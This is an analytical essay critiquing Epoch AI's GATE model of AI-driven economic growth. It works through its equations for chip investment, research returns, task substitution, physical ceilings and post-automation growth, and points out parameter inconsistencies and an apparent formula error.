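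The default timescale is based on 635 plants, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, depending on the region. These data support two years for building a plant under normal conditions. They provide little evidence about the exponent, which Epoch set above the 2 used for ordinary capital because the supply chain for AI chips is so specialised. Golub calls the paper's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial, though he values having explicit formulas to argue about. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also reviewed the paper, thinks GATE is better than earlier takeoff models at representing how AI revenue becomes investment in chip plants.

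### Research on chips and algorithms

The same equation governs both kinds of research. If S is software efficiency, its yearly growth rate is

θ × S^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ × (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_0)

where S_max is the ceiling and S_0 the starting level. For hardware, H replaces S. The constant θ makes growth match its observed rate at the start: 27.5 per cent a year for hardware, with $100 billion of research spending, and 70 per cent for software, with $5 billion.

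The default λ of 0.14 means that research spending has a weak effect on the growth rate. Spending ten times as much multiplies the rate by only 1.4, and spending a thousand times as much multiplies it by 2.6.

Two other terms slow research down as efficiency improves. One, S^(−φ), represents ideas becoming harder to find. With software returns of 1.25, it cuts the growth rate by 23 per cent for each tenfold gain in efficiency. The other is the ceiling term, which slows progress from the first day, long before efficiency gets near its ceiling. The default software ceiling is four OOMs above the starting level, so each OOM gained removes a quarter of the original growth rate. When software is halfway to its ceiling in OOMs, this term alone has halved its growth rate, and making up for that would take 140 times the research spending.

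The table shows how long successive tenfold gains would take if research spending stayed at its starting level.

| Research | Returns (λ/φ) | First tenfold gain | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.25 | 6 years | 11 | 24 |
| Software | 0.44 | 8 | 23 | 83 |
| Hardware | 5.2 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| Hardware | 1.8 | 10 | 16 | 27 |

Spending a thousand times as much throughout would divide all of these times by 2.6. The software times assume that efficiency initially doubles every 16 months, the figure from which Epoch derived its growth rate of 70 per cent a year. The equation implies that this rate is continuous, as Epoch's hardware rate is. If so, software efficiency would initially double every 12 months, and the software times would be about a quarter shorter.

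The returns hardly affect when the first tenfold gain in either technology arrives, but they shift the third tenfold gain in software by decades. They should therefore matter most to the date of full automation when T is high and full automation requires several orders of magnitude of software progress. When T is low, more chips and the first, easy gains may be enough.

The lower returns in the table follow from the values of φ printed in the technical paper, and there is a good argument for them. The original λ of 0.4 comes from research on Stockfish, a chess program, where the input was human labour. Epoch multiplied it by 0.35 to convert labour into money, which implies that spending 10 per cent more buys about 3.5 per cent more research labour, with the rest going on higher pay. Researchers' pay does not affect how quickly ideas become harder to find, so the conversion should lower λ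 and leave φ unchanged. The lower figures are then the returns to money, and the higher ones are the returns to labour.

On this reading, leaving φ unchanged was correct, and the documentation's value of 1.25 for software is too high alongside a λ of 0.14. The correct treatment of hardware is less clear. Epoch AI says Davidson obtained 5.2 by comparing growth in FLOP per dollar with growth in research inputs measured in real dollars. If he adjusted those dollars only for general inflation, 5.2 is already the return to spending, and multiplying it by 0.35 would count the rising price of researchers twice.

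The conversion also becomes less plausible as a run progresses. It fits a world where more research means competing for scarce people. Once AI can do the research, the extra labour comes from chips, and there is no obvious reason for its price to rise in the same way. In the paper, Epoch AI says that a lower λ suits research with human bottlenecks and that total spending becomes a more relevant measure as AI takes over, but each run uses a single λ throughout. With an exponent of 0.4, ten times the spending would multiply the growth rate by 2.5 instead of 1.4.

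### When the ceilings bind

The software ceiling is the most speculative of the three limits. Epoch AI considered three arguments for it. A theoretical minimum for the size of an image classifier suggests that a leading system could have used about 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) less training compute. Comparing Davidson's estimate for training AGI with the computation a human brain does in 30 years suggests room for a reduction of about 12 OOMs. The third is that algorithms have improved by about four OOMs since 2014 and could plausibly do so again. The default of 10^4 follows the third argument, which gives by far the lowest ceiling.

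With research spending at its starting level and returns of 1.25, the first tenfold gain in software takes five to seven years for any ceiling between 10^2 and 10^12. The third takes 11 years if the ceiling is 10^12 and 24 years at the default, and never happens if the ceiling is 10^2. Like the research returns, the ceiling therefore matters little if the world needs one tenfold gain in software but a great deal if it needs three.

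Epoch based the hardware ceiling of 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar on the energy efficiency of the best possible chips of today's type, electricity at a tenth of its present price, and chips that last ten years. The energy figure assumes 4-bit arithmetic, but the starting efficiency uses the H100's 16-bit speed. The paper also gives a 16-bit limit on energy efficiency, about 16 times lower, but Epoch doesn't use it. Using 16-bit precision for both would lower the ceiling to roughly 10^22, which is inside the permitted range. Hardware could then improve by four orders of magnitude instead of five.

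The heat limit caps how much computing the world can do in a year without dangerously warming its surroundings. If the stock of chips is Q, usable compute is Q / (1 + Q/limit), so half of the stock is usable when Q equals the limit, and usable compute never exceeds the limit. At the default of 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, the limit is irrelevant to full automation, because even with no software progress, doing the whole 10^34 eFLOP run in one year would use 0.005 per cent of it.

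The heat limit matters only when several inputs are extreme at once. If T is 10^41, the full-automation run needs about 3 × 10^38 eFLOP. The lowest heat limit, 8.6 × 10^34 FLOP a year, assumes that chips remain well short of the best possible efficiency and that computing uses as much energy as the whole world does now. If the software ceiling is also at its lowest, 50 times the 2025 level, the world can never produce more than 4.3 × 10^36 eFLOP a year. The run would then take more than 70 years, even if it used all the world's compute. With a software ceiling of 100 times the 2025 level, the minimum in the documentation, it would take about 37 years.

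Neither limit has this effect alone. With T still at 10^41, the run could finish in under five months with the lowest heat limit and the default software ceiling, or in about 12 days with the default heat limit and the lowest software ceiling. A one-at-a-time test of the heat limit would therefore show no effect. Only a global sensitivity analysis that happened to combine low values of both limits with a T near 10^41 would show the decades of delay.

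Another physical limit could bind much earlier, but GATE leaves it out. Epoch AI cites work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that the time needed to move data between and within chips can severely restrict training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. These figures count actual operations, before any adjustment for better algorithms. Even if software had improved a hundredfold, the default full-automation run would need 10^32 FLOP, which is above that range. GATE doesn't model electricity supply separately either, although Epoch names it as a constraint that could substantially change the timing.

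### Software progress without more chips

Some AI researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms, the improved systems do still better research, and capabilities soar without many more chips or much economic growth. Potlogea and Ho say this can't happen in GATE. They define an explosion as a rise in software efficiency of several orders of magnitude within a year. They say this is technically possible in the model, but only if the whole economy can grow at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000 per cent a year.

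Under the research equation, the first two orders of magnitude of software progress take about 17 years at starting spending and returns of 1.25. Making that progress in one year would require research to go 17 times faster. Because λ is 0.14, this would take about 500 million times the spending, or about 23,000 times present world output.

This depends almost entirely on the exponent λ. If λ were 0.4 and returns stayed the same, the cost would be about $25 trillion, a little under a quarter of world output. If λ were 1, the top of Epoch's range, the cost would be less than $1 trillion. Potlogea and Ho's claim is right for the default, but the research equation doesn't support it for every permitted setting.

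Even a burst of that kind would lack the feedback people usually have in mind, in which better AI directly speeds up research. Research progress in GATE depends on spending, so better AI speeds it up only by first raising output.

Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that researchers who believe in a software explosion consider this far too conservative. Suppose we change the equation so that AI does all software research and the stock of chips is fixed. Research labour then grows in proportion to software efficiency, S, because each improvement allows the same chips to run more researchers. With the exponent for labour at 0.4 and φ at 0.32, the growth rate is proportional to S^0.08. It rises as software improves because the return to labour, 1.25, is above 1. The return to money of 0.44 no longer applies, because the research doesn't require hiring people.

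Whether progress accelerates also depends on the ceiling. The S^0.08 term raises the growth rate by 20 per cent for each tenfold increase in S, but the default ceiling subtracts a quarter of the starting rate each time, so growth slows from the start. Growth accelerates only if the ceiling is above about 10^5.4. With a ceiling of 10^12, it would accelerate for the first six and a half orders of magnitude. The evidence on returns is consistent with either acceleration or slowdown, since the estimates Epoch cites for software range from 0.5 to 3.

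Software could still improve very fast without accelerating if AI suddenly supplied far more research labour than people do now. A thousand times as much labour would speed up research 16-fold, which would be enough to improve software a hundredfold in about two years.

The best reply to this is that research also needs computing for experiments, and a fixed stock of chips limits how much is available. Epoch gets its $5 billion for software research by multiplying 50,000 researchers by $100,000 each, reasoning that algorithmic progress comes mainly from their effort. If experiments matter as much as effort, a thousandfold increase in labour would achieve much less. GATE has no input that represents this disagreement. A user who expects AI to automate its own research can speed up software progress by raising λ and the software ceiling, but the money for it still has to come from the wider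 economy.

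## Task substitution and growth during and after automation

GATE pays for chips and research out of world output, so the growth of compute depends partly on how much richer automation makes the world. The full production function in the technical paper is

Y = A × E^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

Here Y is GWP, E is the labour composite, K is ordinary capital, F is a factor in fixed supply such as land, and A is the productivity of everything outside AI. The exponents α and μ set how strongly output depends on K and F. By default, α is 0.35, A is constant, and μ is 0, so F has no effect.

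The labour composite combines the work on every task, from the easiest (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1):

E = (∫ E_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

E_i is the number of people plus the number of digital workers on task i, so a digital worker is a perfect substitute for a person within a task. Substitution between tasks is much harder. Economists usually measure it by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. GATE's default ρ of −0.65 gives an elasticity of 0.61, and the range of ρ from −5 to −0.2 gives elasticities from 0.17 to 0.83.

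Suppose AI doubles the work done on half of all tasks while the work done on the other half stays the same. At the default ρ, the composite rises by 36 per cent. If AI instead increases that work a thousandfold, the composite rises 2.86-fold, and even an infinite increase would raise it only 2.9-fold.

This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, who noticed in the 1960s that a string quartet still needs four players however productive the rest of the economy becomes. Activities whose productivity doesn't improve take up a growing share of spending and hold back total growth. In GATE, these are the tasks that people still do.

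### How far partial automation can raise output

Suppose AI does a share f of all tasks, so cheaply that those tasks are never scarce. Because ρ is negative, their terms in the integral shrink to zero and only the human tasks count. If workers can move, the whole workforce, L, spreads over the remaining tasks, with L/(1 − f) people on each. The composite then can't exceed

L × (1 − f)^((1−ρ)/ρ)

If workers can't move, the people whose tasks AI takes over stop contributing and every other task keeps the staff it had. The ceiling is then

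L × (1 − f)^(1/ρ)

The table shows both ceilings as multiples of the composite in a world with no automation. The figures in brackets show what happens to output if the stock of ordinary capital stays the same. (As before, most of the calculated figures follow from Epoch's formulas and are not its own results.)

| Share of tasks AI does | ρ = −0.65, workers move | ρ = −0.65, workers stay | ρ = −5, workers move | ρ = −5, workers stay |
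|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 (1.2) | 1.2 (1.1) | 1.1 (1.1) | 1.02 (1.01) |
| 30% | 2.5 (1.8) | 1.7 (1.4) | 1.5 (1.3) | 1.07 (1.05) |
| 50% | 5.8 (3.1) | 2.9 (2.0) | 2.3 (1.7) | 1.15 (1.09) |
| 70% | 21 (7.3) | 6.4 (3.3) | 4.2 (2.6) | 1.3 (1.2) |
| 90% | 345 (45) | 35 (10) | 16 (6.0) | 1.6 (1.3) |

If ordinary capital has time to grow in proportion to output, output rises by the same multiple as the composite, so the bracketed figures are short-run limits.

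Epoch AI says in its documentation that output rises 2.25-fold when ρ is −0.5 and labour is unlimited on a third of tasks. The formula for workers who don't switch tasks gives exactly 2.25, but this is the increase in the labour composite. Output would rise only 1.7-fold until capital caught up.

Letting workers move between tasks multiplies the ceiling by 1/(1 − f), whatever the value of ρ, so a large rise is possible even with very strong bottlenecks. If ρ were infinitely negative, so that no task could make up for any other, automating 90 per cent of tasks would allow no increase if workers stayed in their original tasks. It would allow a tenfold increase if they moved, because ten times as many people could do each remaining task.

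Epoch AI says in its paper that the movement of workers typically has modest effects on the path of output. This is reasonable for the early stages of automation at the default ρ, since movement raises the ceiling only 1.4-fold when AI does 30 per cent of tasks. It is much less convincing when bottlenecks are strong, because the logarithm of the ceiling rises 1 − ρ times as much with movement as without it. That is 1.65 times as much at the default ρ, but six times as much at ρ = −5.

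The simulation starts with a tenth of tasks automated, so part of the rise in the table has already happened. At the default ρ, and with workers moving, increasing the automated share from 10 to 30 per cent raises the ceiling 1.9-fold, and increasing it from 10 to 90 per cent raises the ceiling 264-fold. The simulation also starts with so much compute for the easiest tasks that the composite is within a tenth of 1 per cent of its ceiling. Running more AI on those tasks would add almost nothing, so nearly all of AI's early contribution to growth has to come from automating more tasks.

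### How fast the ceiling rises

When workers can move and capital is fixed, the ceiling on output grows at a rate of

0.65/(1 − σ) × (yearly rise in f)/(1 − f)

The last term explains why growth accelerates even if automation proceeds at a steady pace, since each further percentage point of tasks automated is a larger fraction of the work that people still do. If training compute grows by one OOM a year, the automatable share rises by about 15 points a year once compute passes the onset. At the default ρ, the ceiling on output then rises by about 28 per cent a year at first, 50 per cent when half of tasks are automatable, and 250 per cent when nine-tenths are. At ρ = −5, the rates are 13, 24 and 118 per cent.

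Lowering ρ from its default to −5 therefore cuts these rates by about half, and raising it to −0.2 makes them 2.4 times as high, so the full range of ρ changes growth during automation about fivefold. Raising the FLOP gap fraction from 0.4 to 0.8 only halves the rates, by halving the points gained per OOM. So ρ should matter more than the FLOP gap fraction for growth in this period, although Epoch's list of the inputs that matter most includes the FLOP gap fraction but not ρ.

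The fixed factor also has a large effect. Raising μ from zero to 0.3, the top of its range, lowers the exponent on labour from 0.65 to 0.35. With capital fixed, automating 90 per cent of tasks could then raise output 7.7-fold instead of 45-fold. The 7.7-fold rise is close to the sixfold rise at ρ = −5, the setting of ρ with the strongest bottleneck.

### Doubts about the substitution parameter

Epoch set the default ρ by averaging the values that correspond to elasticities of 0.45 and 0.87, the ends of the range that Knoblach and colleagues estimated in 2019. This range leaves the strength of bottlenecks very uncertain. Automating 30 per cent of tasks allows a 1.9-fold rise in the composite at an elasticity of 0.45 and a 15.5-fold rise at 0.87. Averaging the elasticities instead of the values of ρ would give ρ = −0.52 and raise the ceiling at 90 per cent automation from 345-fold to about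 870-fold.

A more basic problem is that these estimates describe substitution between labour and capital, whereas ρ describes substitution between tasks, and there is no strong reason for the two to be equal. Where GATE combines labour with capital, it fixes their elasticity at 1, above the range that Knoblach and colleagues found. If that elasticity were also 0.61, unlimited labour could raise output only fivefold before capital started to catch up. GATE has no such limit, so it probably makes the middle of the transition too fast.

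Some growth economists expect bottlenecks to be far more severe. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* describes a paper by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which these bottlenecks, or "weak links", leave output only 4 per cent higher by 2040. Epoch AI accepts that a single constant ρ is a considerable simplification, and says the Baumol effect might be stronger if the model included goods that differ in how easily they can be automated and that consumers can't readily swap for one another.

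### The cost of running digital workers

The ceilings assume that AI is cheap on every task it can do, but in GATE new abilities are initially very expensive to use. The compute that a digital worker needs on task i is

max(1, training threshold of task i / C_T)^m × 10^(15 + 9i) eFLOP a year

C_T is the size of the training run before any adjustment for run-time compute. The first factor raises the compute requirement for tasks that AI can do only with extra compute at run time, and the second is the minimum requirement. With the default inference multiplier, the first factor reaches 10^5 on the hardest task that AI can do at any given moment.

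The table shows the cost of a digital worker on the newest task at four points in the transition. The dollar figures are the price of the chips at 2025 efficiency.

| Share of tasks automatable | Training run | First cost, eFLOP a year | Minimum cost, eFLOP a year | Price of chips, first and minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (onset) | 10^28.1 eFLOP | 10^20.9 | 10^15.9 | $800; under 1 cent |
| 50% | 10^30.7 | 10^24.5 | 10^19.5 | $3 million; $32 |
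| 90% | 10^33.3 | 10^28.1 | 10^23.1 | $13 billion; $130,000 |
| 100% | 10^34 | 10^29 | 10^24 | $100 billion; $1 million |

Chips and algorithms will have improved by the time these tasks become automatable. But even if effective compute were a thousand times cheaper, a single digital worker on the hardest task would at first need $100 million of chips. A person's work is worth about $20,000 a year at the start of the simulation. Bottlenecks would raise that to perhaps $750,000 by the time AI does 90% of tasks, which is still far too little to justify spending $100 million on chips.

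People still have work to do when every task first becomes automatable. Matching today's workforce, spread evenly over all tasks, would then take about 7 × 10^36 eFLOP a year, 700 times the size of the training run. If training continues until the run reaches T without help from run-time compute, AI no longer needs extra run-time compute to make up for a smaller training run, and the same work takes about 1.7 × 10^32 eFLOP a year, about 1/40,000 as much. If the run grows by one order of magnitude a year, it would reach T in autumn 2035, two and a half years after every task becomes automatable. Potlogea and Ho also distinguish between what AI can do and what it does, saying in a note that full automation means AI systems are capable of every task, whether or not they perform them all.

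The distinction also changes how to read a test of the inference multiplier. Raising it from 10^5 to 10^7 brings full automatability one OOM closer, but a digital worker on the hardest task then needs 10^31 eFLOP a year at first instead of 10^29. The date is earlier partly because tasks count as automatable when AI needs even more compute to do them. The run itself is 10.8 OOMs from reaching T for every value of the multiplier.

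The two inputs that set the minimum run-time compute for tasks don't appear in the equation for the automatable share, so they can't directly change the date of full automatability. But together their ranges put the minimum for the hardest task anywhere from 10^20 to 10^28 eFLOP a year, which could shift automation's economic effects by years.

Equation 15, which sets run-time compute, also conflicts with Epoch AI's statement in its FAQ that training compute drops to zero once full automation is reached. At the default settings, another order of magnitude of training at that point would cut the compute needed to run the hardest task by a factor of 100. The planner should therefore have a good reason to keep training for up to 2.5 more orders of magnitude. Epoch may have meant the later point when this extra training is finished.

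### Growth once AI can do everything

If AI can never do some tasks, automation makes the world richer but can't sustain rapid growth. Suppose the automatable share stopped at 80 per cent. The composite could rise to about 60 times its level without automation, and capital would catch up. After that, the economy would grow only as fast as the population, at 0.25 per cent a year.

Full automation removes this ceiling because digital workers can do every task and the economy can accumulate them like machines. With μ at zero, doubling both compute and ordinary capital doubles output. Economists call this an AK economy, after the equation in which output is a constant, A, times capital, K. The return on investment doesn't fall as capital accumulates, so growth can continue even without technological progress.

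How fast it grows depends on how much the planner chooses to invest. An extra dollar of consumption per person is worth c^(−η) to the planner today. Invested at a yearly return r, the dollar becomes e^(rt) after t years, but discounting and rising consumption both reduce what each dollar is then worth to the planner. On the best path, investing the dollar and consuming it are equally good at every moment. That requires consumption per person to grow at

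(r − β)/η

or, in words, the return on capital minus the discount rate, divided by risk aversion. Population growth cancels out.

Suppose the return is 34 per cent a year and the discount rate is 5 per cent. With the default risk aversion of 1.45, consumption per person grows at 20 per cent a year and doubles every three and a half years. If risk aversion doubles to 2.9, growth falls to 10 per cent and doubling takes seven years. Across the permitted range of risk aversion, growth falls from 29 per cent when it is 1 to less than 5 per cent when it is 6. The discount rate matters much less. With risk aversion at its default, raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 per cent lowers growth from 21 to 19 per cent.

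In GATE, doubling risk aversion would reduce growth by somewhat less than half, because slower growth lowers adjustment costs, which makes chips cheaper and raises the return on them. To grow at 20 per cent a year and replace the 30 per cent of chips that wear out, the world must add half of its stock each year, and adjustment costs raise the price of chips to 3.75 times what it would be without them. At 10 per cent growth, the world must add 40 per cent, and the multiple is about 3.

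Adjustment costs probably matter a lot here, because the return on digital workers before those costs is very high. Once the surcharge is gone, one unit of the labour composite needs about 5 × 10^21 eFLOP a year at the default ρ. That takes $5,000 of chips at 2025 prices, and the unit initially produces about $15,000 of output a year. At ρ = −5, it needs seven times as much compute, because the economy can't shift away from the tasks that need the most compute. Bottlenecks therefore still lower the return after full automation, but they no longer cap output.

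### What slows growth or ends it

A fixed factor such as land brings back diminishing returns. With μ at 0.3, doubling compute and ordinary capital raises output by only 62 per cent. In the example where the return is 34 per cent after subtracting the 6.5 per cent of ordinary capital that wears out each year, and ignoring adjustment costs, output per unit of capital halves once both stocks have grown tenfold. The return is then about 14 per cent, and consumption per person grows at 6 per cent instead of 20. Growth stops when the stocks are about 66 times their original size. With μ at 0.1, it stops only after they have grown about 290,000-fold, and with μ at its default of zero, land never stops it.

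The heat limit eventually has a similar effect on labour. At the default settings, the world can't use more than 2 × 10^42 eFLOP a year, even with software at its ceiling. This is enough for more than 500 million digital workers for each person in today's workforce, if each digital worker needs as much compute as the hardest task does at its minimum. If the digital workforce grew by 20 per cent a year, it would take about a century to grow from one digital worker per person to that number. With the lowest heat limit and the lowest software ceiling, the maximum is about 1,200 per person, which the same growth would reach in 35 years. After the limit is reached, only ordinary capital can grow, and its returns diminish until growth fades out.

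GATE leaves out technological progress outside AI, the main source of growth in rich countries today. Because the model holds A constant, an economy in which AI made no further progress would eventually grow at 0.25 per cent a year, compared with a recent historical average of about 3 per cent. Adding 1 per cent a year of non-AI technological progress would raise long-run growth before full automation by about 1.5 percentage points, since people would also build more capital in response.

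The omission matters more after full automation. A rising A would increase the return on capital every year, so growth would accelerate. If AI also sped up research in general, the feedback could make growth hyperbolic, with output heading towards infinity within a finite time. Epoch AI left this out partly because unbounded consumption is hard to handle in a model that maximises lifetime welfare. In the current model, growth levels off after full automation largely because A is assumed to be constant. Epoch AI wants to test whether it would still level off if technology kept improving.

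### Why bottlenecks affect dates only indirectly

The equation for the automatable share includes compute but not ρ, so AI needs the same 8.3 OOMs of training growth before it can do every task, whether bottlenecks are strong or weak. ρ can change the date of full automation only by changing how quickly that growth happens.

One way it does so is through output. When AI does half of all tasks, output at fixed capital can reach at most 2.6 times its starting level at the default ρ and 1.6 times at ρ = −5. If the planner spends the same share of output on AI in both cases, its AI budget differs by only 0.2 OOMs. When AI does 90 per cent of tasks, the gap in output is almost sevenfold, but only 0.7 OOMs of training growth remain. So bottlenecks affect output most when little time is left for that effect to change the automation date.

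Bottlenecks between tasks also affect the planner's incentive to invest, and the direction of this effect is unclear. Stronger bottlenecks make partial automation less valuable, so investment takes longer to pay off and the planner may delay it. But more of the benefit then comes from automating the last few tasks, which is a reason to put more compute into training and less into running existing AI. A planner who knows that full automation will remove the bottleneck may therefore hurry towards it even when ρ is very low.

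## What Epoch's own simulations report

Each year's investment depends on what the planner expects later, so the equations don't determine how fast the planner will expand compute. For example, the value of a chip bought in 2025 depends on how many tasks AI can do in 2030, which depends on spending in every year between. Epoch AI found the model too complex to solve with a formula, so a computer searches for the best investment path. It starts with a guess at the whole path, calculates households' lifetime welfare, and keeps adjusting the path to raise welfare. Each path consists of 800 numbers, because the planner makes five choices a year over 160 years.

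Simulation is especially important for the discount rate and risk aversion, which affect automation only through the planner's choices. Raising either should reduce early investment in AI. If a dollar invested today pays off only after t years, it must return at least

e^(βt) × (c_t/c_0)^η

dollars to be worthwhile, where c_0 and c_t are consumption per person now and in year t. Suppose consumption per person quadruples in ten years. With the default inputs, the dollar must return $12. Raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 per cent raises this from $10 to $15, but raising risk aversion from 1 to 6 raises it from $7 to about $6,800. (Calculated figures in this section again follow from Epoch's formulas and are not its own results.)

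The real difference would be smaller, because a planner with a risk aversion of 6 would consume more now and accept slower growth. Still, risk aversion should affect early investment far more than the discount rate does. Epoch AI suggests varying both inputs to see how aggressively the planner invests, but neither its paper nor its two posts report a run that changes only one of them.

### The default run

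The table lists the results that Epoch has described, with the settings it gives for each.

| Run | Settings given | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Default | All | About $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025; 23% growth in 2027; growth above 20% with 30% of tasks automated and above 30% with 50–70% |
| Stronger bottlenecks (lower ρ) | None | Growth still accelerates greatly in most cases |
| Modest research returns | None | Enough compute to automate most tasks within two decades |
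| Full automation impossible | A limit of 80% as an example | Similar dynamics if the limit is high enough |
| R&D wedge | Apparently 10 | 2025 investment barely changes |
| R&D wedge and uncertainty | Wedge of 10; 50% belief that automation stops at 30% of tasks | 2025 investment falls from 24% to about 15% of GWP |
| All three add-ons | As above, and workers can't move | 12% growth at 40% automation; above 30% around full automation |

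Potlogea and Ho put AI investment in 2025 at $25 trillion in their main text and 24 per cent of GWP in a footnote. With GWP at $110 trillion, $25 trillion is 23 per cent. Epoch AI's release announcement gave 20 per cent, or nearly $20 trillion. Epoch doesn't explain the difference, which may come from rounding or changes to the model between March and June 2025.

Potlogea and Ho justify the figure by noting that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to the owners of AI after full automation. Bringing full automation forward could therefore be worth a huge upfront investment. This argument fits a private investor better than GATE's planner, who gains nothing when income moves from people to the owners of AI. But the planner would gain just as much, because one digital worker for every person would double the labour composite and raise output by 57 per cent,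 or $63 trillion a year, before ordinary capital had time to grow.

According to the announcement, much of the $25 trillion comes out of investment in ordinary capital. The planner can do this for a while with little loss of output. Ordinary investment is about $30 trillion a year on Epoch's figures, and taking the whole sum from it would shrink the capital stock by 5 or 6 per cent in the first year and output by only about 2 per cent.

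Adjustment costs limit how many chips the investment can buy. Spending all $25 trillion on chips would add 5.5 times the starting stock of compute in a year. The $200 billion that Epoch estimates for 2024 would add 1.3 times the starting stock, so spending 125 times as much buys 4.3 times as many chips.

The planner could start automating more tasks without adding chips, by moving compute from running AI to training it. The onset requires a training run of about 1.1 × 10^28 eFLOP, and the simulation begins with 10^28 eFLOP a year for running AI. If nine-tenths of that compute went to training, the run would reach the onset in 15 months. The switch would lower the labour composite by only about 0.2 per cent, because AI already does far more work on the easiest tasks than the economy can use.

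In GATE, the onset depends on the initial compute for running AI because the world's AI computing can be redirected like this, which no real decision-maker could do. Epoch's informal ranking omits this input. At the bottom of the input's range, 10^27 eFLOP a year, reaching the onset through the same switch would take almost 13 years without new chips. The delay would be much shorter in practice, because $25 trillion of chips would expand such a small stock about elevenfold in the first year.

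With so much compute available for training, growth reaches 23 per cent in 2027, the headline figure for the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Potlogea and Ho consider this prediction extremely unlikely to come true, and they developed the three add-ons partly in response.

### Growth at a given share of automation

Growth above 20 per cent with only 30 per cent of tasks automated seems to conflict with the ceiling on the labour composite. That ceiling rises only 1.9-fold between 10 and 30 per cent automation, which allows output to rise by about 50 per cent if ordinary capital stays the same. At 20 per cent growth a year, output would reach the limit in a little over two years, or in three and a half years if capital grew as fast as output.

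The results are compatible because 20 per cent is the growth rate when automation has reached 30 per cent and is still rising. If automation stopped there, growth would soon fade.

The growth rate depends on how quickly the automated share is rising. If AI is cheap on every task it can do and capital is fixed, growth of 20 per cent at this point requires the share to rise by about 8.5 percentage points a year, which takes a little over half an OOM of extra training compute. If training compute grew by only a tenth of an OOM a year, growth at the same share would be less than 4 per cent. Growth is so fast at 30 per cent automation in the default run partly because the planner has spent trillions of dollars to get through the transition quickly.

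Potlogea and Ho's plot of growth against the share of automated tasks therefore can't be used to predict growth in a world where compute expands more slowly, even if that share is the same.

### Bottlenecks, research returns and limits to automation

Potlogea and Ho expected the Baumol effect to restrain growth more than it did. They report that much stronger bottlenecks typically did not prevent a massive acceleration in the first five years. They don't say which values of ρ they tried or how often growth failed to accelerate. The appendix they cite for the calculation explains only the default value.

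The production function makes their finding plausible for workers who can move. The table shows growth at 30 per cent automation, assuming the automated share rises by 8.5 percentage points a year, AI is cheap on the tasks it can do, and ordinary capital is fixed.

| Strength of bottlenecks | Workers move | Workers stay |
|---|---|---|
| Default (ρ = −0.65) | 20% | 12% |
| Bottom of the range (ρ = −5) | 9.5% | 1.6% |
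| No substitution between tasks | 8% | 0% |

When workers can change jobs, growth is well above its historical average even if no task can substitute for another, but when they can't, strong bottlenecks almost eliminate the acceleration at this stage. The claim that Baumol effects are weak therefore depends heavily on how easily workers change jobs. Epoch has not published a run that combines a low ρ with workers who can't change jobs, the combination most likely to overturn the claim.

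In its announcement, Epoch AI says that even with modest returns to hardware and software research, the world can produce enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. This is less demanding than it sounds. Making half of all tasks automatable takes a training run of about 5 × 10^30 eFLOP, which is 500 times the compute the world has for running AI in the simulation's first year. Even with the lower research returns discussed earlier and no increase in research spending, software becomes ten times as efficient in about eight years and hardware in about ten. Together, these gains provide 100 times as much effective compute for the same investment, so the world needs only five times as much investment in computing to complete the training run in a year.

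Full automation requires a run 2,000 times larger, which is much more likely to need later efficiency gains that depend heavily on research returns. The published result therefore does not rule out a large effect of research returns on the date of full automation.

Epoch AI also says in its documentation that the dynamics are generally similar if some tasks can never be automated, provided a large enough share can be. With a limit of 80 per cent, the labour composite could still rise about 45-fold from its starting level, so the planner has almost as much reason to automate quickly as it would with no limit. A limit of 30 per cent would allow only the 1.9-fold rise, and the planner should invest much less.

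### The R&D wedge

The R&D wedge, ξ, makes the planner act as if its research spending were ξ times smaller. The planner then expects efficiency to grow in proportion to

(research spending / ξ)^λ

For the gain in the growth rate from an extra dollar of software research, Epoch AI gives the formula

θ × λ × S^(−φ) × (research spending / ξ)^(λ−1)

This lacks a factor of 1/ξ, which comes from differentiating the expression above. Without it, the wedge has the opposite of its intended effect. Because λ − 1 is negative, a wedge of 10 would make an extra dollar of research look seven times as productive. The missing factor is probably a mistake in the write-up, since Epoch describes a planner who invests too little.

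With the factor restored, the wedge works in the right direction but has little effect. The perceived gain is ξ^(−λ) times the true gain, so with λ at 0.14, a wedge of 10 makes the perceived gain only 28 per cent smaller than the true one. Epoch says that the planner underestimates the returns by a factor of ξ, which for the same wedge would be a reduction of 90 per cent. A reduction that large would require a wedge of about 14 million, but the maximum allowed is 20.

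A wedge of 10 should reduce research spending by about 31 per cent, compared with 93 per cent if the planner really undervalued research tenfold, assuming efficiency gains are equally valuable in both cases. Because progress responds weakly to spending, the smaller cut would slow it by 5 per cent and the larger by 31 per cent.

The wedge has a tiny effect on 2025 investment, so Potlogea and Ho infer that firms' failure to capture the benefits of research doesn't fully explain why the world invests so much less than GATE's planner does. They may be right, since the wedge applies only to research and the planner can still buy chips. But if the playground uses the formula as corrected here, they tested only a mild form of the problem.

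The planner also does not learn as a real investor would. It fixes its whole investment path at the start and does not adjust it when research produces more than expected. Epoch considered letting the planner revise its choices every year but found that this would take too much computation.

In the documentation's version, the wedge also lowers the true returns, so a wedge of 10 would slow progress by 28 per cent at any given level of spending, in addition to the effect of lower spending. That version should delay full automation considerably more, even if investment in 2025 is almost the same.

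### Investor uncertainty

With the uncertainty add-on, the planner assigns probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the possible automation curves and chooses the investment path that maximises

p₁U₁ + p₂U₂ + …

where U₁ is households' lifetime welfare if the first curve is true, and so on. As soon as AI can do more tasks than a curve allows, the planner rules that curve out and reconsiders its investments.

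Risk aversion strengthens the effect of uncertainty. If automation stops early, the planner has wasted money while the world is still relatively poor and an extra dollar of consumption is valuable. If automation succeeds, most of the gains go to people who are already rich, so an extra dollar is worth less to them.

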